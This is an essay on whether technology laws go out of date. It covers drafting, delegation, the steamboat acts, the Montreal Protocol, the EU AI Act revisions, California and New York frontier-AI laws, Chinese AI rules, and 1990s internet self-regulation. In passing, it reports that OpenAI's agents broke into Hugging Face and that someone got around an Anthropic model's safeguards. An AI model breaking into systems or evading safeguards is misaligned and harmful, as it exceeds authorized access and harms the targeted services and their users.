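Bennett Moses uses an example from car safety to show the limits of technology-neutral drafting, the usual advice for making a law last. A law requiring every car to have anti-lock brakes shuts out other ways of stopping quickly, so legislators might instead require cars to stop within a set distance on a wet road and let manufacturers decide how. If someone then invented a car with poor brakes that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, it would be illegal even though it would save lives, which was the point of the law.

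Legislators could keep broadening a rule toward its underlying purpose until it required everyone to act so as to preserve human life. A law like that would cover every invention, but a car manufacturer could not tell from it what to build. Bennett Moses therefore advises legislators to write a rule at the most general level that still works in practice, and to expect some rules to become outdated anyway.

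That level is sometimes quite low. When Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, the only known way to prevent interference was to keep stations off each other's frequencies. Engineers later found other ways, but a law that left room for them would have been of little use in 1927. Drafters also cannot spot every word that will become ambiguous. In 1800 nobody could have foreseen that one woman might carry another's genetic child, so nobody would have thought to define "mother."

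Neutral wording also gives more power to the people who interpret it. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to protect speech online. Crootof and Ard note that Airbnb has since used it to challenge laws on short-term rentals, which have little to do with speech. They think narrow, technology-specific laws are underrated. Such laws are clear, and they tend to stop mattering when people stop using the technology, which limits the damage from legislators' mistakes. But that works only if the law defines its subject by the harm it is meant to prevent. European law on genetically modified organisms defined its subject partly by technique, which caused problems when new techniques arrived.

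### Leaving the details to an agency

For cars, Bennett Moses would have the legislature let an agency regulate the safe design of vehicles, and leave stopping distances to engineers, who can revise them. The agency would still have no power over a means of travel that was not a vehicle, but it would need to go back to the legislature much less often.

She also wants judges to read statutes in light of their purpose, and law-reform bodies to monitor new technologies. Such a body would list what a new technology allows people to do, then check whether each existing rule still serves its purpose. She concedes that a thorough review could take a professional lifetime, though experience would narrow the search. The review would also expose legislators who use a new technology as an excuse to change a rule they never liked.

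Delegation has its own drawbacks, because unelected officials make important choices and the companies they regulate try to influence them. Lindsey gives the example of the Meat Inspection Act of 1906. The largest meatpackers first opposed federal inspection, but came to support it after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* destroyed public trust in their products. They got taxpayers to pay for the inspectors, while the cost of complying fell more heavily on their smaller competitors.

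Dickinson worries about excessive caution as well as capture. People know whom to blame when the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, but those who suffer because it delayed a useful drug usually never find out. Both dangers are real and call for different safeguards, but neither clearly favors soft law, since self-regulation gives the industry even more influence than a captured agency would.

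### What *Loper Bright* changed

In June 2024 the US Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to adapt old statutes when it overruled *Chevron v. NRDC* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, decided in 1984, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Writing in 2007, Bennett Moses had counted on *Chevron* to let agencies settle quickly how a statute applied to a new technology.

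How much flexibility an agency has lost depends on its statute. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details, or use a word such as "appropriate" that leaves the agency some latitude. Within those limits the agency can revise its rules as before, although since 2022 the Supreme Court has also required clear authorization for rules of major economic or political importance. Agencies can no longer rely on an ambiguity in an old statute and change their reading of it later.

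The Federal Communications Commission, for example, classified broadband as an "information service" in 2002, which meant light regulation, and then reversed itself in 2015, 2017 and 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and threw out the latest classification. The agency's loss of flexibility is easy to exaggerate, because the reversals had followed changes of president more closely than changes in the network.

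Congress can deal with the new doctrine in future statutes by stating which details an agency may revise. This does not help with existing statutes, which are the most likely to be applied to a technology that Congress never considered.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This suits a legislature that is unsure how well a law will work, but the choice of date is also a guess, and a law can lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, had broad support in both parties but expired at the end of September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it temporarily six weeks later. An expiry date also gives an industry a second chance to defeat a law after the scandal that prompted it has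 faded.

A scheduled review keeps a law in force but requires someone to reexamine it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, and every three years officials hear requests for exemptions. Crootof and Ard count exemptions for 14 classes of works, but they also cite scholars who think the process serves the public badly, and its handling of phones suggests why. Officials allowed owners to unlock their phones in 2006 and again in 2010, then decided in 2012 not to extend the exemption to new phones. Congress restored it by statute in 2014. How well a regular review works depends on the people who conduct it and on whether the users who need an exemption have the time and money to keep asking.

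### Three steamboat laws

The United States regulated steamboats in 1838 and strengthened the law twice in the next 33 years. The table follows Lindsey's account.

| Act | What it introduced | What it failed to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1838 | Inspection of hulls, boilers and engines; "suitable" lifeboats | It did not define "safe" or "suitable," and local judges chose the inspectors |
| 1852 | Detailed boiler tests, licenses for pilots and engineers, set amounts of lifesaving equipment | Local officials enforced it unevenly, and it did not ban racing |
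| 1871 | A national inspection service, licenses for captains and mates, power to limit passenger numbers | It still depended on inspectors doing their jobs |

Congress passed the 1838 Act ten weeks after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Judges knew no more about boilers than Congress did, and most people who understood them had a financial interest in the industry, which disqualified them as inspectors. Inspectors applied different standards for suitable equipment. The *Henry Clay* was carrying about 500 passengers and had two lifeboats when it was wrecked on the Hudson in July 1852, and at least 70 people died.

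Congress passed the second act 33 days later. It was far more exact, and the large fall in explosions that Pierce describes followed within five years. But in April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps. More than 1,700 died. The law already required proper boiler maintenance, but the operators and the officials responsible had ignored it. The 1871 Act therefore concentrated on enforcement, and the Coast Guard still traces its marine safety work to that act.

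Very little of this history fits the premise that technology makes rules out of date. The first act was too vague from the day it passed, and the problem with the second was that people broke it, not that it was outdated. The main exception is that Congress used the 1871 Act to update the boiler specifications to reflect nearly two decades of engineering.

Lindsey writes that steamboat safety needed no massive reform after 1871, which is too generous. In 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York with rotten life preservers that an inspector had passed that spring, and more than 1,000 people died. The steamboat laws are good evidence that a legislature can improve a binding rule with experience. They also show the risk of relying on disasters to prompt improvements, since the three acts came 14 and 19 years apart.

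### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, contains a procedure that lets governments revise it without waiting for a disaster. Governments first agreed to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and spray cans, from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. They knew the science was unsettled and substitutes were still in development.

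The treaty therefore requires expert panels to review the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years. Based on these reviews, the parties can adjust the timetable for any chemical already on the list. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The new timetable binds every party about six months after official notice, without ratification, including any that voted against it.

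The parties soon used the procedure. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. In practice they have decided by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder for one government to hold out.

Most treaties are much harder to change. Crootof and Ard mention two old agreements that hold submarines to the same requirements as surface warships, although submarines are more vulnerable and work differently. The agreements are technically still in force, and the governments that signed them strain to explain why they are not in breach.

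Quick adjustment weakens accountability, since a country can become bound by a stricter duty that its legislature never approved. The procedure is also limited to chemicals already on the list. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Adding HFCs to the list took a formal amendment in 2016, which each country had to ratify. The treaty had other advantages that a law on another technology might lack. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes arrived quickly, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Even so, the treaty shows that a binding rule can be changed after it is signed.

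### Dickinson's case for general law

Dickinson would have lawmakers seldom pass technology laws, because such laws can go out of date. He argues that the law of negligence, fraud, defamation and product liability already covers most of what people fear from a new technology, because it applies to a harm whatever tool caused it. If a chatbot falsely reports that someone took part in a riot, the company may be liable even though no human wrote the sentence. This could happen if the company's careless design produced the falsehood, or if it learned of the error and kept publishing it.

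Dickinson accepts that AI will sometimes make it hard to show who was at fault, as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there. But courts have dealt with hidden causes before. They can presume carelessness when it is the normal cause of that kind of accident, or hold a manufacturer liable without proof of fault. In litigation over Toyotas that accelerated suddenly, a judge let the claims proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software bug. Legislators, by contrast, have to guess how a technology will develop while its largest companies lobby them. Dickinson would therefore allow new technology by default until it demonstrably causes harm.

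His best example of a law gone wrong is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to catch hackers, and ten years later extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. The Act made it an offense to "exceed authorized access," a phrase that some courts read broadly enough to cover an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in a case about a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons. The Act's history is strong evidence that a technology law can grow far beyond its purpose. But the courts took 35 years to settle the question, which is a reason to doubt a plan that relies on them to keep the law up to date.

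Dickinson's history of the elevator raises a similar doubt. He presents it as a machine that ordinary negligence law could handle, until legislatures added fussy rules about ropes and operators. But in an 1895 Wisconsin case he cites, the court dismissed an injured person's claim against an elevator manufacturer because the two had no contract with each other. Courts relaxed that requirement over the following decades, and strict liability for defective products came only in the mid-twentieth century. General law eventually adapted, but people hurt in the meantime often had no claim against the manufacturer.

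Harm that a court can deal with only after it happens is the harder test. Negligence law applied to steamboats from their first commercial voyages, but boilers kept exploding. In the 1838 Act, Congress told courts to treat a burst boiler as evidence of negligence, much like the presumption Dickinson suggests for AI accidents. This was not enough either, and the large improvement came with the inspections and licenses of 1852.

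Liability prevents harm only if a company can foresee it, expects victims to be able to prove their case, and has enough money to pay them. People harmed by damage to the ozone layer could not prove their case, because no one with skin cancer could show whose spray can or refrigerator had caused it. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, but they usually require evidence that a particular injury is likely, which people lack when a technology is new.

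Dickinson is more persuasive about harms that money can repair. A misleading website or a false accusation injures an identifiable person who can sue, and existing law covers both fairly well. He is also right that requiring advance approval harms people too, such as patients who die waiting for a good drug. That is a reason to be selective about which products need approval. He does not rule out new law, but asks that legal change be "rare, modest, and general."

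The American drug law of 1938 arguably meets at least the last of those conditions. Under the 1906 law, manufacturers did not have to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before any new drug went on sale. The requirement named no chemical or manufacturing process, and it still applies today, including to kinds of drugs that lawmakers in 1938 did not foresee.

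## AI laws written while the technology changed

The American drug law of 1938 lasted partly because it named no chemical or process. The European Commission tried something similar in April 2021 when it proposed the EU's AI Act, which sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants.

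### General-purpose models

This made little sense for a product with many purposes. A large language model can write a wedding speech, rank job applicants or find a bug in a program, and the company that trains it may not know which of these its customers will use it for. Officials from the member states had begun adding text on general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament added its own rules for such models in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the models to codes of conduct instead, but the deal negotiators reached in December included binding duties.

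Providers of general-purpose models must now document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

Leicht argues in *A Moving Target*, an essay on AI policy, that the EU's drafters kept writing rules for the technology of the day, which then changed. They first regulated finished systems, just as developers were turning to general models. Then they added a threshold for the computing used in training, just as developers began to get better results by having models compute more while answering. The EU had to make further adjustments in the code of practice that helps companies comply. Leicht supports transparency rules and opposed a ban on state AI laws that the US Senate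 had just rejected, but thinks nobody yet knows enough to write a comprehensive law. Leicht also considers laws that would take effect only once AI passed some test, but doubts anyone could write a test both precise and hard to game.

Leicht is partly right about the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including extra computing at the time of use. A count of training operations misses much of this. But they find that more computing in initial training still helps, so the count still has some value. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, and put a model that falls below it in the systemic-risk group.

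The episode supports the staleness premise. If the EU had passed the 2021 text within a year, its AI law would have had no rules for the models that soon mattered most. The slow negotiations gave legislators time to notice the gap before the law applied to anyone.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the Act's first high-risk rules were due to apply. The table separates the main changes to the Act by cause and includes the earlier addition of general-purpose models.

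| Change | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models, added before adoption | The technology had moved on |
| New ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, from December 2026 | Such systems had spread widely |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027 | Late standards, guidance and national authorities |
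| Rules for high-risk systems inside products moved from August 2027 to August 2028 | The same |
| Extra time, until December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the output of older generative systems | Companies needed time to adapt |
| Weaker duty to train staff in using AI | Cost to companies, especially small ones |
| Machinery moved out of the Act's direct reach | Overlap with existing machinery law |

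The longest delays had little to do with technical change. The high-risk rules require companies to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system, and nothing that developers released between 2021 and 2026 made those duties obsolete. Companies lacked detailed technical standards for complying with the rules because Europe's standards bodies had missed their deadline. Governments were also late. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

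The European Commission first proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's proposal would have given the people writing the standards, many of whom work for companies the rules cover, some control over when those rules took effect.

The influence of lobbying is harder to judge. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The missing standards gave the Commission a good reason to delay the high-risk rules even without lobbying, but they do not explain the weaker training duty or the special treatment of machinery. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the final vote, presents the whole package as part of a drive for "simplification"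 and a more competitive Europe. People can support or oppose that aim regardless of how fast they think AI is changing.

The ban on "nudification" is a better example of technology getting ahead of the law. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the ban followed a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The original Act had no such ban, although software for undressing people in photographs had existed since at least 2019. But its drafters had required the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review.

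The new ban avoids naming a technique. It covers systems intended to make such images and systems that will foreseeably make them because the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must keep up with the state of the art, so a provider's duty grows as safeguards improve. But a company cannot be certain in advance which safeguards a regulator will accept.

The revision took about eight months from proposal to publication. That is fast for a law covering 27 countries and suggests that a binding rule can change almost as quickly as a negotiated code when legislators want it to. But companies that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 got no credit for it, and they may doubt that the next deadline will hold.

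### Enforcing the Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but legislators gave companies another year before the Commission could enforce them. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement could begin, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Act already required reports of serious incidents, so outdated wording does not explain the failure.

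The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates frontier models started with 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), but the Commission still moved fairly quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the powers began. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

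Specialists expected enforcement to matter more than wording. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European experts over two rounds in 2024. In the first round, 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. The second round asked what would keep European AI law from going out of date. Enough resources for enforcement ranked first, with 84 percent calling it important, and giving officials power to update the details ranked second, with 78 percent. A technology-neutral definition of AI got 61 percent. Most respondents were academics, officials or staff of think tanks and campaign groups, and only one person from industry answered the second round, so the survey provides little evidence of what companies think. Eighty percent disagreed that the EU should go on relying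 on self-regulation, which shows that people can believe AI will develop too fast for governments and still want binding law.

### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

Unlike the EU's first draft, California's SB 1047 focused on the models themselves. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit those plans to the state attorney general, and be able to shut down models under their control. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

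Only part of Newsom's explanation for vetoing the bill concerned the pace of change. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that the bill could give people "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology" because it covered only large and expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting or for important decisions, and applied strict standards even to basic tasks if a large model performed them.

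The last complaint is in effect a call for a law about uses of AI, which the EU proposed in 2021 and then found inadequate. Such a law can miss a general-purpose model, but small dangerous models can fall outside a law about large ones. The EU eventually regulated both uses and models.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted a responsibility to regulate the industry and agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted a different binding rule, based on better evidence about what AI systems can do, and did not argue that soft law would be enough.

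### The $100 million threshold

A more precise objection to SB 1047 was that its definition would soon stop covering models it was written to cover. The bill applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. In 2024 these two tests covered roughly the same models. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that training with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 but $31 million in 2029, which is below the bill's cost threshold.

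If the cost falls by the same proportion every year, the yearly factor *r* must satisfy

155 × *r*⁵ = 31, so *r* = (31/155)^(1/5) ≈ 0.725.

The cost therefore falls by about 28 percent a year. It reaches $100 million after *t* years, where

155 × 0.725^*t* = 100, so *t* = ln(100/155) / ln(0.725) ≈ 1.4.

That puts the crossing at about mid-2025, within a year of when the bill would have become law. From then on, the bill would not have covered a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, because the training would have cost less than $100 million. The table shows the smallest model the bill would have covered in each year, assuming developers pay the projected price.

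| Year | Projected cost of 10²⁶ operations | Smallest model covered, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | $112 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | $59 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | $43 million | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

Actual prices may have fallen even faster. Lindsey cites a second-hand report that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

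The bill allowed a state agency to revise the computing figure from 2027, but not the dollar figure. The agency could have exempted more models by raising the computing figure, but if a model fell below the dollar figure, lowering the computing figure would not have brought it under the bill.

How bad this would have been depends on the bill's purpose. If legislators wanted to cover the most advanced models at any given time, the dollar test would have worked as long as leading developers kept spending more than $100 million on each one. But if a model trained with 10²⁶ operations was dangerous enough to need a safety plan in 2024, an equally capable model would be no safer in 2029 just because it cost less to train. It might be more dangerous, since more people could afford to train one.

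Dickinson and Frazier worry about the opposite problem, that a rule will cover too many models. This is likely to happen with a fixed computing threshold used on its own, such as the EU's, which will cover more and more ordinary models unless somebody raises it. California's drafters avoided this by requiring a model to meet both tests, but the combined requirement covered too few models.

Legislators had foreseen part of the difficulty. An early version of the bill also covered models below the computing threshold if a developer could reasonably expect them to perform as well as models above it. Technology companies and trade associations objected, and the legislature removed the clause by the summer of 2024. Newsom then faulted the bill for leaving out smaller models. The finished bill would have aged badly, partly because opponents had persuaded legislators to remove wording that would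 have helped it last.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a replacement, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for defining a frontier model but drops the training-cost test. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

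These duties resemble what some supporters thought SB 1047 required. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz described that bill's safeguards as mostly a matter of having a policy, publishing it and following it. But SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut down their models, which SB 53 does not.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two tests as SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. On the projection above, the price of 10²⁶ operations was dropping below $100 million at about that time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate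 specificity." She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amendments replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue test makes the law less likely to go out of date, because a company's revenue does not fall when computing gets cheaper. The penalty cut has nothing to do with technology. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

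A revenue test also leaves a gap, because a company with rich investors and few customers could train a very powerful model and escape the main duties. The two states would handle this gap differently. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York gives its financial regulator broad power to write rules under the Act. The regulator can also accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

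Both laws should go out of date slowly, because they require companies to write down their safety practices and follow them but specify little about what those practices should be. A company can change its methods as the technology changes and still comply. It can also comply by following a weak plan. The laws make something like a company pledge legally binding, so it is riskier to break, but they do not make the pledge itself stronger. The year's delay after SB 1047 led to a rule that is easier to keep current, partly because it requires less of companies.

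### China's series of narrow rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wrote a new rule for each kind of AI as it became important. The CAC issued all the rules below jointly with other agencies.

| Rule | First public draft | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms; let users switch off personal recommendations; do not use personal data to charge unfair prices |
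| "Deep synthesis," such as deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | Label synthetic content that could mislead people; check users' identities |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register services that could influence public opinion; respect limits on training data and political content |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden markers |

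The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted its deep synthesis rule in November 2022, days before ChatGPT appeared. The rule already covered software that generates text, so it was of some use for chatbots, but it was narrow and contained little about training data. The CAC published a draft rule on generative AI less than five months later.

That draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate, which nobody can do for billions of pages of text. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the data, and it exempts research and services that the public in China cannot use. A Taipei Times (2024) column presents such changes as a sign that the regulator was willing to work with industry. They also show that public comment can catch a bad technical assumption before it becomes law, even in a process of only three months.

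The rules have changed what companies do. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023, after the government cleared them, and by the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services. The rules did not stop Chinese developers from building strong models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivaled leading American ones. This is weak evidence that regulation was harmless, because nobody knows what the companies would have built without it, and much of their work fell under the exemption for research. There is little good evidence on whether the rules have reduced fraud or other harm.

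Safety is also difficult to separate from censorship, because the assessments check that a model's answers fit official "socialist values." Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* suggests that the CAC chose licensing for generative AI partly because it usually carries out its mandate through licensing, and warns that this favors large, established companies. Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023) gives a more commercial motive, that Chinese leaders expected clear rules to make the public trust AI and use it more.

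The Chinese record suggests that even if rules go stale, writing narrow ones need not be a mistake as long as the agency keeps adding to them. A democracy could use the same method by delegating the work to an agency, but the speed would be harder to match, because Chinese companies have little chance of overturning a CAC rule in court.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The US government also showed in June 2026 that it could act on AI within days, without a new statute. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to show new frontier models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) calls it "a textbook example of soft law."

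On June 12, less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers, telling it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut both models down worldwide. Lawfare describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

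Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company replied that the weakness was narrow, that rival models on the market carried the same risks, and that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Both models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

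Existing export law was broad enough to cover a technology that Congress had not had in mind, but it was poorly suited to it. If the danger was that people could get around a model's safeguards, a user's nationality was a poor guide to who would misuse it. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. Lawyers also doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review calls the regulations a strained fit, and notes that a Biden administration rule would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the export-control list. The Trump administration had rescinded that rule in May 2025. The government therefore lacked a suitable rule partly because it had repealed one, which is a different problem from technology making a rule obsolete.

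Critics focused on the lack of procedure. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework. Just Security points out that nobody explained why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress says the result is a licensing system voluntary "in name only." Lawfare's October analysis reports that OpenAI, for instance, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

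Commerce could act so quickly because Congress has exempted export controls from notice and comment and from most judicial review, the two procedures that people who argue that rulemaking has ossified usually blame for delay. Those procedures would have slowed the department, but they would also have required it to publish its evidence and explain why the order applied to one company.

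## The early internet and online privacy

In the 1990s, long before frontier AI, American officials chose voluntary measures for the commercial internet. Defenders of soft law cite the growth that followed more often than any other evidence. Those years are also a good test of the substitution premise, because researchers repeatedly counted how many websites had adopted the privacy protections that industry groups promoted.

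### The 1997 framework

President Bill Clinton released *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* in July 1997. In it, the White House argued that technology was changing at "break-neck speed" and that regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted," especially if they applied to a specific technology. The White House wanted private companies to lead and industries to regulate themselves where possible. Clinton directed federal agencies to follow the same principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

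Clinton's officials still wanted binding statutes and treaties to make electronic contracts enforceable and protect copyright, and they thought government should act against fraud. On privacy they preferred self-regulation to new law, but promised to reconsider if it failed. They were already worried about companies that collected data from children, and warned that government might have to step in if industry did not act promptly.

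The internet then grew very quickly. *Privacy Online* (2000), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, estimates that as many as 90 million Americans were using the internet regularly by early 2000. Advertisers spent $4.6 billion online in 1999, up from $267 million in 1996. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, later wrote that digital communications had flourished under the framework's principles.

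Voluntary technical standards made much of this possible. Engineers at bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) agreed on how browsers and websites should exchange pages, and no government required anyone to comply. W3C (1997) published a note on how closely its methods matched the framework. Thierer gives the example of domain names, such as those ending in .com. In 1998 the Clinton administration began handing management of them to ICANN, a private nonprofit, and the US government gave up its last contractual control in 2016. The system kept working while the number of users grew enormously.

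Standards of this kind largely enforce themselves, because a website that ignores them will not load properly and its owner loses visitors at once. Ignoring a privacy code does not stop a site from working, and may bring in more advertising revenue. Thierer concedes that soft law is more likely to achieve lasting results on technical matters than on privacy or safety.

In 1994 video game companies set up a ratings board, and the makers of the leading consoles built its ratings into their machines so that parents could block unsuitable games. Later in the decade, a group of technology companies asked websites around the world to label their own pages in a similar way. Few did, and the organizers eventually gave up. A few console makers could make the game ratings work, but nobody had similar control over the web.

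### Section 230 and other binding rules

Many people credit the internet's growth to Section 230, which Congress passed in February 1996, nearly 17 months before the framework. Under Section 230, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a review defames a restaurant owner, the owner can sue the reviewer but generally not the site. A New York court had ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post, partly because it screened other posts. Section 230 let companies moderate their sites without becoming liable for the posts they missed.

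Section 230 is a binding rule, even though it reduced the legal burden on websites. No industry code could have replaced it, because companies cannot agree among themselves to take away someone else's right to sue. Thierer's account implies that the voluntary system depended on this statute. He calls it a "hard law enactment" that led to more reliance on soft law, since websites could then write and enforce their own content rules.

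Other binding rules helped. Federal law limited a cardholder's losses from unauthorized credit card charges to $50, so typing a card number into an unfamiliar website carried little risk. Regulators had required the largest telephone companies to offer their lines to computer services on equal terms, which made it easier for independent companies to sell dial-up access. The FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999) counts 91 enforcement actions over online fraud since 1994, against more than 200 companies and individuals. The Constitution also limited Congress's power. Days before Clinton released the framework, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sending indecent material to minors online, which Congress had passed together with Section 230.

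Light regulation probably contributed to the growth. Anyone could open an online shop in 1997 without applying for a license, and a licensing system would surely have kept some people out. But it is hard to say how much difference the lack of a general privacy law made. Sweden had had a binding data-protection law since 1973, yet about 46 percent of Swedes used the internet in 2000, compared with 43 percent of Americans, according to the International Telecommunication Union. A better argument for light rules might be that the companies that came to dominate the internet were mostly American, but those companies also had a huge home market, strong universities and far more venture capital.

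In any case, the substitution premise is about protection, and an industry can grow quickly whether or not it treats its customers well. Growth without a privacy law is evidence about the economic cost of having one. Finding out whether soft law protected people in the meantime required examining what websites were doing.

### Three rounds of surveys

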